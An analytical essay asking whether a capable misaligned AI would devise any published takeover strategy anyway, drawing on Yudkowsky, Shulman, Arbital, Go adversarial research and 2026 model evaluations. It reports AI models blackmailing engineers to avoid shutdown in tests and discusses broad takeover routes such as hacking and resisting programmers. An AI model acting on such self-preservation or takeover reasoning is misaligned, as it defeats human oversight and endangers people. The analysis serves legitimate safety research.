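# Would a capable misaligned AI devise any published takeover strategy anyway?

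## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often publish accounts of how an AI system might take power from humanity. AI companies train their models on text from the public internet, which includes these accounts, so some people worry that the writers are giving future systems ideas. The usual reply is that an AI able to carry out such a strategy could devise it, or something better, without help, so withholding the strategy protects nobody.

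A researcher thinks of a way that an AI could get control of something important, and she can't find anyone who has described it before. She would like to post it on a forum, where people who could prevent it might read it. But she knows that AI companies train on forum posts, and that next year's models will probably learn from hers. If the argument is right, she can disregard the risk of teaching it to those models.

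### How a posted strategy reaches a model

A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, first learns by predicting text. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed forecast of how superhuman AI might arrive, describes this process. Early in training, the network has something like reflexes, such as predicting "you" after "Pleased to meet". By the time it has trained on roughly an internet's worth of text, it has a great deal of knowledge and can imitate almost any author's writing, since both help it predict the next word. Developers then train it to follow instructions.

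Ordinary prose suits this kind of learning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, compared two ways of teaching a model the company's written principles for the model's conduct. Models that trained on the material as documents recalled it better than models that trained on it as questions and answers in a chat. The comparison used whole sets of documents on one subject, and a single forum post is a much weaker signal. But a model with web access can also find the post while it works, even if it never trained on it.

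The researcher fears a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Her unpublished draft contains all or part of a takeover scenario, an account, factual or fictional in form, of how an AI might gain lasting power over humanity. *AI 2027*, a well-known example, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

### What the proponents say

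Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, answer the worry in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), under the heading *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*. They say silence is impractical because someone on the internet will always talk about the dangers. They also say that an AI that becomes unsafe when people voice concern about its safety is badly designed, and that its builder is at fault. Their main argument is that an AI smart enough to be dangerous can work out alone that "resources are useful" and that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", even if its training text never states either. The coffee line means that a machine with any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't finish the task afterwards. They conclude that silence would do almost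 nothing about the danger from superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and would badly hamper the human response.

These examples are easy because they are general truths about what nearly any goal requires, and a competent planner reaches them in a step or two. They suit the worry Yudkowsky and Soares were addressing, that public discussion might introduce the general idea of an AI that has different preferences from ours and takes over. Their reply is weaker as a defense of publishing a detailed strategy, because an AI could see that resources are useful without thinking of a particular way to get them.

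The forum post *ASI Already Knows About Torture* has the most quotable version of the argument, though its subject is narrower than takeover ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). The writer asks whether public discussion might teach a future system to extort people by threatening mass suffering, and answers that worrying about this is like a snail worrying about giving humans ideas about an advanced tactic called "slime". The analogy doesn't quite work, because people know about snail slime from looking at snails.

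The post gives three reasons for thinking secrecy useless, and they cover different cases. The first, from the snail joke, is that a superintelligence is by definition vastly cleverer than we are. The second is that such a system will already have read the whole internet, so secrecy comes too late. The third is that threats are an obvious strategy. People have threatened one another with torment for millennia, cartels and terrorist groups still do it, and the general idea appears throughout the training data. All three reasons apply to threats, but only the first applies to a researcher's new idea. Nobody has posted her strategy, so no model has read it, and if it were obvious she would probably have found it in print.

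*Strategies to prevent AI annihilation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to human defences instead of AI attacks. The writer proposes several tactics for persuading a superintelligence to keep humans alive, accepts that any future system will read them, and sees no point in hiding ideas that the system could work out for itself. But the writer then argues, in some tension with this, that even a superintelligence cannot know everything, so it must rely on simplified models of the world and its judgements will lean towards readily available information. The writer therefore recommends filling the training text with reasons to treat humans well.

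Both halves can be true only if publication gives the AI no new ideas but changes how much weight it gives to the ideas it has. That position is coherent but awkward for a proponent, because if a friendly suggestion gains weight from being in the training text, a hostile strategy could too.

Some people who otherwise accept the argument worry that an AI could be brilliant at the few skills a takeover requires but too narrow to produce many incidental ideas of its own. They hold this doubt even though it seems arrogant to suppose that an AI able to overpower humanity would need ideas from a forum. The snail comparison doesn't cover such narrow systems, because it assumes an AI that is better than people at everything.

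### Scenarios as lower bounds

Many scenario authors offer their examples as a minimum for what an AI could do, without claiming that a real AI would follow the same plan. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a forum post about whether such nanobots are a real threat or a dead end, calls Yudkowsky's most famous example, which involves molecular machinery, the "lower bound" scenario. The reasoning is that if people can come up with one way for an AI to win, a cleverer planner can do at least that well.

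A strategy that physics or engineering rules out does not set a minimum for what a capable AI could do. It is also of little use to an AI that reads about it, so if the only concern is giving AIs ideas, a mistaken example is the safest kind to publish.

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has thought at length about how a takeover might go, said that any plan people can describe will be worse than the plan of minds that have considered the matter for the equivalent of thousands of years. He credited the point to Yudkowsky. Shulman still thought rough outlines were worth giving, because if an event is likely, it should not be hard to think of a few ways it could happen.

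Patel objected, on Yudkowsky's behalf, that you can be sure a strong chess program will beat you without being able to say how. If you could, you would play as well as the program. Shulman replied that you can still describe the general approach: strong players build up a better position and later convert it into captures and checks. Similarly, an outsider can name the broad channels open to an AI, including hacking and bargaining with human factions, without knowing which software flaw it would use. Shulman took the skill of effective human politicians as "a lower bound" on how well the AI could bargain.

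The exchange supports the argument in one respect. Shulman describes only an outline, and an AI that acted on it would have to work out every detail itself, which looks like the harder part. A chess program gains nothing from an amateur's advice to build up a good position. Similarly, a system that can find and exploit an unknown flaw in well-defended software would presumably identify hacking as an option without help. This reasoning doesn't apply to the researcher's post if she has found one of the details.

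Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the story in their book, which follows an AI called Sable, "isn't a prediction". They explain in the supplement's *Resources for Part II* that any one path soon becomes improbable, even if each choice along it is plausible. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they write that they chose a beginning that was plausible and easy to write, and that the plot arbitrarily follows one of many routes to the same end. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they describe that phase as deliberately slow and comprehensible compared with other plausible scenarios. Because they chose the route with readers in mind, it is unlikely to be the best route for an AI.

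Proponents also claim that many different strategies could lead to takeover, which supports the argument even if an AI would never think of a particular researcher's strategy. If a dozen others would work as well, withholding that one changes little, because the AI only needs to find one that is good enough. This support is weaker where few strategies would work, or where defenders have blocked most of them.

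Calling a human plan a lower bound assumes that the AI plans at least as well as the human who wrote it. That assumption is disputed when the system is not clearly superhuman, so the argument supports less than its proponents sometimes want. Some scenarios are also not presented as lower bounds. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed at predictive accuracy, which they call impossible but worth attempting, and they planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios. A forecast of what an AI would really do is more interesting to an AI than a story written for clarity.

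### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has two premises and two conclusions.

1. The misaligned AI in question is able to carry out the strategy.
2. Any AI able to carry out the strategy is able to devise it, or something better, unaided.
3. So publication has no counterfactual effect on the AI.
4. So withholding the strategy gives no protection.

Step 1 limits the discussion to AIs able to carry out a strategy, since an AI that cannot act on a strategy gains no power by reading it. But "able to carry out" covers both skill and position. A system might have the ability because it is ingenious, or because people have already given it control of valuable accounts and machinery. In the second case, it could perhaps follow a plan that it would never have thought of, which would make step 2 doubtful even though step 1 is true.

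The argument depends mostly on step 2, which claims that an AI becomes able to devise a strategy no later than it becomes able to execute it. In theory, this premise is close to true by definition if the AI has instrumental efficiency, meaning that its chosen strategy always does at least as well by its own goals as the best one you can think of. That leaves open whether an AI smarter than a strategy's authors would have instrumental efficiency, and whether the premise holds for AI systems near human level, which are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Experiments are also relevant, particularly on whether AI systems find things that nobody has written down and what happens to a model's abilities when developers withhold knowledge from its training.

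Step 3 moves from "could" to "would". The counterfactual effect of publication is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose an AI would need a month of computation and risky trials to find a route, but can read the same route in a forum post in a second. Step 2 holds because the AI could have devised the strategy itself, yet publication still saves it a month and some risk of getting caught. Step 3 therefore depends on whether publication draws attention to a strategy or shortens the search for it.

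Step 4 also has a gap, because withholding a strategy could protect against human readers even if it has no effect on the AI. A person may have the resources to carry out a plan but not the imagination to invent it, so the argument fails for many human adversaries. Even if step 4 were sound, it would remove only one reason for silence, and whether the researcher should publish would also depend on what the world gains from the post.

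### Means and motives

A deliberate takeover requires both a motive and the means. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* includes both in its definition: an AI counts as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to takeover, and only if it judges that the attempt has a realistic chance of success. The argument that a capable misaligned AI would devise any published strategy anyway concerns only the means. It is a reasonable response to concerns about publishing a strategy, but it doesn't address the fear that stories about hostile AI make AI hostile, because a system might be able to devise a takeover plan without ever having wanted one.

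There is substantial evidence that training text about AI affects how often a model chooses misaligned actions, which is easy to mistake for evidence that it affects which strategies a model can devise. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the amount and kind of text about AI in their training data. They gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. On the main set of questions, the model trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the figure to 31%. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AIs, which made up about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. On a second set of questions, for which the team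 had written no documents, adding the documents about misbehaving AIs made no difference.

One of those scenarios came from a passage in *AI 2027*, in which an AI designs its own successor and must decide whose goals the successor will serve. As in every other scenario, the test spelled out both options, so the models never had to invent a course of action. The results show that published text can shift what a model is disposed to do, but they don't show whether a model needs published text to find a strategy.

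Kutasov and colleagues also studied disposition. In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The team thinks safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on expectations about AI behaviour, most likely learned from science fiction. Training on documents about the company's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Yudkowsky and Soares give a cruder example in a footnote to their reply. Version 3 of xAI's chatbot Grok declared itself "MechaHitler", and version 4 took up the name after reading posts about the episode. They blame Grok's design, but the posts still changed how a model behaved. The claim that a clever AI can work things out alone does not address that effect.

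If a rational AI attempts a takeover only when it sees a realistic chance of success, then an AI that already wants to take over may hold back because it has no workable plan. Publishing one could lead it to act without changing what it wants.

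## Does it follow from the AI being smarter than the authors?

It follows only under a quite demanding definition of "smarter". An AI can outperform people at most tasks and still miss an idea that one of them has had, so being more intelligent in general doesn't establish the argument's second premise, that an AI able to carry out a strategy could also devise it or something better. Yudkowsky has defined a stronger property, instrumental efficiency, that would very nearly establish this premise.

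### What instrumental efficiency gives you

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you in a domain if the strategy it chooses there always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best one you can think of. "You" can be one person or all of humanity. Arbital was an online reference work with many articles on AI. Yudkowsky thinks an agent efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain would almost surely be a superintelligence.

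Suppose a misaligned AI is efficient relative to the people who wrote a takeover scenario, meaning that the strategy it would choose on its own serves its goals at least as well as their best one. Reading their strategy gives the AI another option, but that option is no better than the one it would have chosen anyway. So reading it cannot improve the AI's prospects, at least if we ignore the time and risk that its own search would involve.

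For example, an amateur's suggestions don't improve a modern chess engine's chances of winning. If the amateur suggests a knight move that the engine had already chosen, nothing changes. If the engine had examined the move and rejected it, the rejection was sound. If it had never considered moving the knight, the suggestion is new to it, but its own choice is still at least as good.

It matters that the adviser is an amateur, because Yudkowsky offers the comparison only for ordinary people and excludes grandmasters with hours to think. In Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, he contrasts a chess engine from 2015 with one from 1985. The 1985 engine might lose to a fairly strong amateur and might have visible habits, such as moving its queen too often. Somebody who noticed that habit could have improved the engine's play by telling it to move its queen less.

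So an agent is efficient relative to some advisers and not others, and people who write takeover scenarios are not casual spectators. The researcher with the unposted strategy may have spent months on a single weakness. She is then closer to the grandmaster with hours to think, and an AI that is efficient relative to the average person might not be efficient relative to her.

Yudkowsky also says that to meet the definition, the agent must be able to conceive of any useful strategy that people can, which means searching at least as wide a space of strategies as they do. Otherwise people would sometimes do better, because only they would find the best strategy. The agent also needs good judgement, since thinking of an excellent plan doesn't help if it wrongly rejects the plan.

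He acknowledged that, when he wrote, nobody knew of any such agents outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe, where perfect players existed. Even when a chess program was far stronger than any human, its apparent blunders could still be real ones, and it was reasonable to suppose that a person had occasionally seen a better move.

His main everyday analogy is the stock market, and it covers only prediction. Someone who claims to foresee 10% monthly swings in the shares of large companies is almost certainly wrong, because prices already reflect whatever they know. But markets don't choose strategies, and nobody can pay one to design a nuclear plant and be confident that the result will match the best design any engineer could offer. Companies do, often badly. A share price may jump when a company fires a chief executive whose failings traders had known about for years. A proponent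 who assumes that a takeover planner would be instrumentally efficient is therefore extrapolating a long way from board games.

### This strategy, or one as good

People who say that an AI "would think of that anyway" could mean that it would devise that exact strategy (the strong claim) or that it would find something at least as good by its own standards (the weak claim).

Only the weak claim follows from efficiency. The derivation doesn't require the AI to have considered the authors' strategy. Chess programs discard lines of play without following them to the end, and a very strong program may never seriously consider the amateur's knight move. Requiring a wide search doesn't support the strong claim either, because that requirement concerns what the agent can conceive of, and an agent that already has an excellent plan has little reason to list the alternatives.

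Yudkowsky stays within this limit when he uses the idea himself. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Someone predicts that it will follow plan X, and you think of a plan Y that would produce more paperclips. You should conclude that the AI won't follow X, unless Y has a flaw you missed or X is better than it looks. But he says you can't be confident that the AI will follow Y, since it may have found a better plan than either.

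The weak claim, that the AI would find some strategy at least as good as the published one, is enough for the argument. Suppose the researcher's strategy would give an AI a 60% chance of taking over, and the AI has found a different one that gives it 70%. Not knowing her strategy wouldn't lower its chance of success.

The argument holds as long as the researcher's plan is not much better than the AI's own, even if the AI falls short of exact efficiency, which would mean her plan was no better at all. If the AI's plan had a 95% chance of success and hers had 96%, her post would add only one percentage point. It would add fifty if the chances were 10% and 60%.

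Because the strong claim fails, a post can still show an AI a strategy it would never have considered, even if the AI has no use for it. If a published strategy serves the AI's goals exactly as well as its own plan, the AI might switch, and the two plans could affect people very differently. Defenders also can't assume that the AI's best plan has been published, so even if they blocked every published route, the AI might use another.

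### Can you get from "smarter" to "efficient"?

A commenter on the Arbital article tried to prove that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The commenter assumed that an AI corrects any bias it knows it has, and that a superintelligence is, by definition, better than people at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions. Under these assumptions, people couldn't foresee any of its errors, because the superintelligence would have foreseen the same errors and already corrected them.

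The reasoning is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that a superintelligence can predict its own errors. This makes finding one's own blind spots part of the definition of "superintelligence", and an AI could be much smarter than the people who wrote a scenario without having that ability. The proof is also about predictions. It might cover an AI that underrates a strategy it has thought of, because a rating is a kind of prediction, but if the AI never thought of the strategy, there is no prediction to correct.

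KataGo, a leading Go system, was far better than people overall and still not efficient relative to them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to play against KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games while KataGo ran at superhuman settings. The program won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well, and human experts could then copy the method and consistently beat superhuman systems without a computer's help.

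Retraining did not remove the weakness. KataGo's developer repeatedly trained the system on examples of such attacks, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new versions that still worked. One of them won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo could run 65,536 steps of search before each move. That is well below the original win rate, so the training had helped, but the positions are easy for a human to play correctly. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) reports a similar weakness, found with a different method. In at least 58% of the games they selected, the researchers could construct positions in which ordinary people chose better moves than the best Go systems.

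People needed a computer to find KataGo's weakness. The positions that expose it rarely come up unless somebody steers the game towards them, and most human advice to KataGo would be worthless. But efficiency, by definition, must always hold, and in those positions a human player could have supplied crucial information that KataGo lacked.

Chess offers a cooperative example of the same thing. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments allowed people and chess programs to enter alone or as teams. The programs were already superhuman, yet mixed "centaur" teams consistently took first place. If the programs had been efficient relative to their human partners, the partners could not have helped by suggesting moves. But they may have helped by setting up the software and interpreting its output, since later research found that the best centaur players were not the people who did best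 in ordinary chess tournaments.

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) separated the value of the moves from the value of those other skills. They paired Maia, a network trained to imitate strong amateur human players, with Leela, which learned chess purely by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. One manager was an oracle that could simulate how the game would continue after each choice. In one pairing, the partners were about equally strong, scoring 0.40 and 0.35 alone (a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half). The oracle's choices raised the team's score to 0.80.

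They then replaced Leela with increasingly strong versions and left Maia unchanged. Even in the most unequal team, the oracle got better results from the pair than Leela got alone. It rarely chose Maia's move, which suggests that the weaker player had a few valuable moves to offer.

This is weaker evidence against efficiency than it looks. The researchers had Leela play without looking ahead, which removes much of a chess engine's usual strength. The oracle could also predict the opponent's replies exactly, so almost any second opinion might have helped it. And the researchers used no real human players.

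The results with the other managers matter more to the question of publication. Neither a strong chess engine nor a network trained specifically to choose between the partners got anything extra out of the more unequal teams. The partners suggested good moves, but neither manager could pick them out without the oracle's foresight.

Leela had every legal move available to it, so when it passed over one of Maia's better moves, it had misjudged the move. Similarly, an AI that underrates a strategy may still underrate it after reading about it on a forum, unless the author's explanation changes its estimate. Publication should help more when the AI has never thought of a good strategy but would recognise it as good. A post could therefore help an AI that is not efficient, though any particular post might not.

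### What the AI's surprises tell you

Proponents often point out that a superintelligence would do things we can't foresee. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, states this idea more carefully. When an agent is smarter than we are, we are less sure what it will do but more sure how things will turn out.

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, is the standard example. As Patel told Shulman, you can be sure a strong chess program will beat you without being able to say how.

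A hypothetical second program, RandomBlue, shows how this differs from ordinary ignorance. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which Deep Blue would choose, each gets a 5% chance. You then have the same expectations about both programs' next move. But if Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to lose faster, because it has probably seen something you missed, whereas if RandomBlue makes one, you should expect to win sooner.

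This fits the weak claim closely, since you can be confident that the AI will do at least as well as your plan without having any idea how. But it can't be evidence for that claim. You think Deep Blue's odd move is brilliant because you already believe that Deep Blue chooses better moves than you do. If you're unsure whether an AI is like Deep Blue or more like KataGo in a position it plays badly, an odd move could be a blunder.

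A related idea is that an agent is cognitively uncontainable if you can't think of all the strategies it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a strong form in which the agent knows facts that you don't, so you wouldn't recognise its strategy as a good one even if you saw it in advance. For example, someone in the eleventh century would understand a proposal to cool a house by running cold river water over its surfaces, but if they were shown a sketch of an air conditioner, they wouldn't recognise that it would work, because they wouldn't know the relevant physics.

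An AI that can think of things we can't won't necessarily think of everything we can. In the air conditioner example, the modern engineer knows vastly more about cooling than the eleventh-century householder, but doesn't know which nearby stream stays cold in August, as the householder does.

Arbital also points out that in a rich domain, an AI might surprise people by searching a part of the strategy space that they find hard to explore, while being less competent than they are overall. Most anecdotes about algorithms doing something unexpected fit this description. Such an AI would find strategies that no human had considered but miss some that people had thought of.

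Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, uses the same reasoning as Patel to give a short proof of the part that does hold: anyone who could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence would be as smart as it is, which contradicts its definition. Even if you accept this, it shows only that we can't predict some of the AI's decisions, not that the AI could come up with every idea we have. Yampolskiy notes that narrow systems below human level can be unpredictable too.

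Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, draw human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. They extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, and four top grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying examples. This is good evidence that AlphaZero had chess knowledge that excellent players lacked. It doesn't show how much humans knew that AlphaZero didn't, which is what matters to an author worried about teaching an AI something.

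### An AI could be dangerous before it is efficient

Another commenter on the Arbital article raised an objection that is a particular problem here. People who discuss superintelligence, the commenter wrote, usually have in mind systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, while efficiency means roughly being smarter in every way. Neither the safety problem nor the system's economic value changes in kind when a system crosses from one to the other. Efficiency may be enough for many alarming things to happen, but almost all of them could happen without it.

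The commenter allowed one exception, that the threshold is fundamental if you want to know "how hard it is for humans to do anything useful". That is a side issue for most worries about AI, but it is the main issue for publication, because a published strategy is human work and matters here only if it would be useful to the AI. An AI could become dangerous well before human ideas stopped being useful to it. In that range, which includes systems near human level, efficiency does not support the second premise.

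The reply defended efficiency as a very plausible thing to expect from an agent with enough raw cognitive power, and as a quick answer to anyone who predicts that a brilliant AI will do something obviously foolish. But it conceded that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered", meaning that people often assume more than their conclusion requires.

That concession helps the argument about publication less than it helps others. To show that an AI could defeat humanity, you only have to assume that it is much better than people at a few important things, not that it is efficient. But to show that it would gain nothing from reading human strategies, you still have to assume that it is nearly efficient, so that the gap between its plan and the published one is small.

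The reply also said an AI that isn't efficient in any domain can be ignored, since it can't play superhuman chess. This assumes that superhuman play is enough for efficiency, which is hard to reconcile with the article's own remark that chess programs far better than any human could still make real mistakes. KataGo's record in Go also supports the article's view.

A takeover would probably require many skills, including computer security, persuasion and understanding how institutions behave, so a proponent can't rely on efficiency in a single domain, as they could with chess. The AI's plan would have to be as good overall as the authors' plan. An AI that was superb at security but mediocre at judging institutions might learn something from an author with the opposite strengths.

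### What no amount of thinking reveals

Even an AI that was efficient in every domain could learn something from a published strategy, because some facts can't be deduced. Suppose a padlock has four dials, each numbered 0 to 9. A child who has seen the owner open it can open it at once. A superintelligence that had never seen the padlock could work out how the mechanism operates, and guessing that the owner used a birthday might improve its odds. But if the owner picked the combination at random, reasoning can't give it better than a 1 in 10,000 chance on the first try.

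Yudkowsky's definition of efficiency refers to "utility or expected utility", and whether the superintelligence is efficient relative to the child depends on which we use. If we use actual utility, the child's strategy is better, so no agent that lacks the combination could count as efficient. The superintelligence made no mistake if we use expected utility, because every combination looked equally good given what it knew. The second reading is the sensible one, since Yudkowsky says we can't assume that a superintelligence knows the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. It only has to avoid errors in its estimate that we could predict.

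On that reading, the derivation has an exception. An efficient AI gains nothing from the ideas in a published strategy, because it already has ideas at least as good, but it can still gain from the facts. If somebody posts the combination to a four-digit lock, the AI's chance of opening it on the first try rises from 1 in 10,000 to certainty, even though the AI was efficient both before and after reading the post.

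This is easy to miss in the chess example, because both players can see the whole board and the amateur has no private information to pass on. In poker, an amateur who had seen an opponent's cards could give even the world's strongest program useful information.

This exception is limited, because a clever agent can often get what it needs another way, such as by cutting the padlock off, trying all 10,000 combinations or watching the owner. Arbital gives the harder case of a 4,096-bit encryption key, which has far too many possibilities to try. Even a superintelligence might have to steal the key or do without it. How much a published fact helps an AI therefore depends on how easily the AI could have obtained it elsewhere.

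Broad outlines of a takeover, like Shulman's, contain few facts of this kind. But the researcher's strategy might depend on something she happened to discover about how a particular type of institution works in practice. If nobody had written that down, an AI might be unable to infer it from general knowledge, however well it reasoned.

Every published strategy also reveals that its authors have thought of it, a fact that isn't in the plan itself. Before the researcher posts, an AI can only guess whether anyone is watching for her route. Afterwards it knows that she expects it and that her readers may too. That could deter the AI from a route that would have worked, or spare it an attempt that defenders would have caught. An efficient AI could learn this even from a bad strategy that it would never consider using.

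## Does it hold for AI systems near human level?

The argument holds less reliably for AI systems near human level, because the first misaligned AI that could do serious harm may not be smarter than the people who write takeover scenarios, or may be smarter only in some ways. This is the main counter-reply to the argument, and it builds on the point that an AI can be dangerous without being efficient.

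Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists abilities that would make an AI powerful enough to need special safety measures. A commenter on the article complained that Yudkowsky seemed to switch between worrying about extremely powerful agents and placing most of the difficulties at intermediate levels of ability. A scenario author can make the same switch by warning that near-human-level systems will soon be dangerous, then describing a superintelligence when asked whether the scenario might give those systems ideas.

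### Two thresholds

A strategy's execution threshold is the level of ability at which a system could carry out the strategy if told about it. Its devising threshold is the level at which a system would find that strategy, or another at least as good, without help.

Suppose we could measure general ability on a single scale, and the researcher's strategy took an ability of 60 to execute and 70 to devise. A system at 50 could read her post but couldn't carry out the strategy, and a system at 80 would have devised it anyway. Her post would make a system more dangerous only if the system were between 60 and 70.

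If the numbers are swapped, so that devising the strategy takes 60 and executing it takes 70, there is no gap, because any AI able to use her post can also devise the strategy without it. The argument's second premise is that devising never has a higher threshold than execution.

It's hard to see what would guarantee that an AI able to carry out a takeover strategy could also devise it, because carrying it out depends on the AI's position as well as its skill. When people give an AI agent more access, many strategies take less skill to carry out. The agent can then become able to carry out a strategy it couldn't devise, even if its skill hasn't improved.

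However, a system can pass the devising threshold for a particular strategy without being efficient. Arbital calls efficiency relative to human civilization a sufficient but not necessary condition for using any tactic a human can think of. An AI with many blind spots could still find the researcher's strategy if that strategy isn't in one of them.

### How much publication adds

Treating the thresholds as sharp lines is a simplification. As a system improves, it probably goes from very unlikely to find a strategy to very likely, with a long stretch in between where it might or might not. A simple formula deals with this:

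added risk = a(q − p)

Here p is the chance that the AI devises the strategy (or one as good) unaided, q is the chance that it has the strategy after publication, and a is the chance that it then acts on the strategy and succeeds. The risk is a times p without publication and a times q with it, and the formula is the difference between the two.

The risk added by publication depends heavily on p, as some made-up numbers illustrate. For a very strong planner, p might be 0.99 and q might be 1, so publication adds 0.01a. For a near-human-level system, p might be 0.3 and q might be 0.8, so publication adds 0.5a, which is fifty times as much if a is the same for both systems.

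But *a* probably differs between the two systems, since a strong planner is likely to be better at acting too. If *a* is 0.9 for the strong planner and 0.02 for the weaker system, the added risks are almost equal, at 0.009 and 0.010. The counter-reply therefore applies only to a system that is short of ideas but has a reasonable chance of carrying out the plan successfully.

The second q is below 1 because publication doesn't guarantee that an AI will have a usable strategy. The AI may never see the post, or it may read the post and wrongly dismiss it, much as the managers in Shoresh and Loewenstein's chess experiments failed to pick out the weaker partner's good moves.

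The formula also assumes that a is the same whether the AI invented the strategy or read it, which is doubtful. An AI that worked out the plan itself probably knows why each step is there, so it can improvise when a step fails, while an AI that copied the plan might get stuck. Defenders may also have read the post and fixed the weakness. Suppose p is 0.3 and q is 0.8 as before, but publication cuts a from 0.1 to 0.03 for this reason. The risk then falls from 0.03 to 0.024, even though the AI is much more likely to know the strategy.

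### Reasons to expect a narrow gap

The best reason to think so is that planning and acting seem to draw on the same abilities. Carrying out a large plan means making hundreds of smaller ones. For example, when an employee asks an awkward question or a supplier goes bankrupt, the AI has to decide what to do next. No published scenario covers more than a tiny fraction of these decisions. An AI that can handle all of them well has most of the abilities it would need to write the scenario itself.

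An AI may also come up with broad ideas before it can act on them. Arbital suggests that an AI might roughly grasp its situation before it could understand things like mobile phones and internet security in detail. For instance, it might know that its programmers have power over it and that it can't achieve its current goals if they change those goals. It would then have a reason to resist its programmers but no practical way to do so. For outlines of this kind, the devising threshold is well below the execution threshold, and the argument is right.

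Planning is also among the abilities AI companies most want to improve. A company that sells agents for long projects wants them to choose a sensible approach as well as follow instructions, so it has little reason to let a capable agent remain weak at coming up with ideas.

### Reasons to expect a wide one

The case for a wide gap starts from the worry that an AI could be brilliant at the few skills a takeover requires but have few ideas of its own. Arbital gives this worry some support, saying that an AI with enough skill in certain kinds of engineering would have potentially decisive capabilities "regardless of its other cognitive performance levels". An AI could fit that description without being good at thinking of uses for its skill, and a published strategy could supply one.

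A plan can also depend on combining skills from different fields. In Arbital's example, a bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can look at the other's work and see how to build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. Similarly, an AI might be able to perform every step of a strategy without ever putting the steps together, in which case publishing the combination would give it the only part it lacked.

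This comparison fits specialised systems better than the language models people now use. Arbital was describing programs that played chess or Atari games and had no other knowledge. A language model has been trained on text about bees, beavers and structural engineering, and it can usually connect them when asked, though it may be less likely to do so unprompted.

Running many copies of an AI could also make up for weak planning. A single mediocre planner may be unable to carry out a complicated strategy, but a thousand copies might manage it if they had good software tools and could check one another's work. Similarly, an army can carry out a plan that none of its soldiers would have come up with.

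But having many copies also raises p. If each copy has an independent 30% chance of finding the strategy, ten copies have a 97% chance that at least one will find it, and then they don't need the post. The calculation fails if the copies think alike, because they will probably all overlook the same strategies. Every copy of KataGo had the same weakness, and running more of them would not have revealed it. Having many copies therefore leads to a wide gap only if they share blind spots, which copies of a single model probably do to some extent.

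### How uneven are the models of late 2026?

These systems are very uneven, and their weak points are no longer where most people would expect. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is good enough for a paying client to accept. According to 新智元's Chinese-language report *AI打工大排行* (2026), the index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median project took a human professional 11.5 hours.

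Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, completed 41.3% of these projects to that standard, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The same model scored 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and solved two open problems in black hole physics before its release. It therefore still fails at more than half of these ordinary freelance jobs even though it can do original physics.

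The two tests use different scales, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't give the size of the gap. But the comparison suggests that these models are better at knowledge and reasoning than at finishing whole projects. This supports the argument, because if the models find it easier to come up with ideas than to carry them out, a model that can execute a takeover will probably have had the ideas for some time.

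The index also suggests that long plans are still difficult. As a rough illustration, if a strategy consisted of five projects like these, and the AI had a 41.3% chance of completing each with no second attempts, it would complete all five about 1% of the time. But a real agent could often try again, and a takeover would not depend on some of the skills the index tests, such as animation. 新智元 also reports that projects on this index that take people longer are not reliably harder for AI.

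Two other tests looked at ideas and execution within the same task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, gave some of their own work to leading models. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six newer models met the standard for employees.

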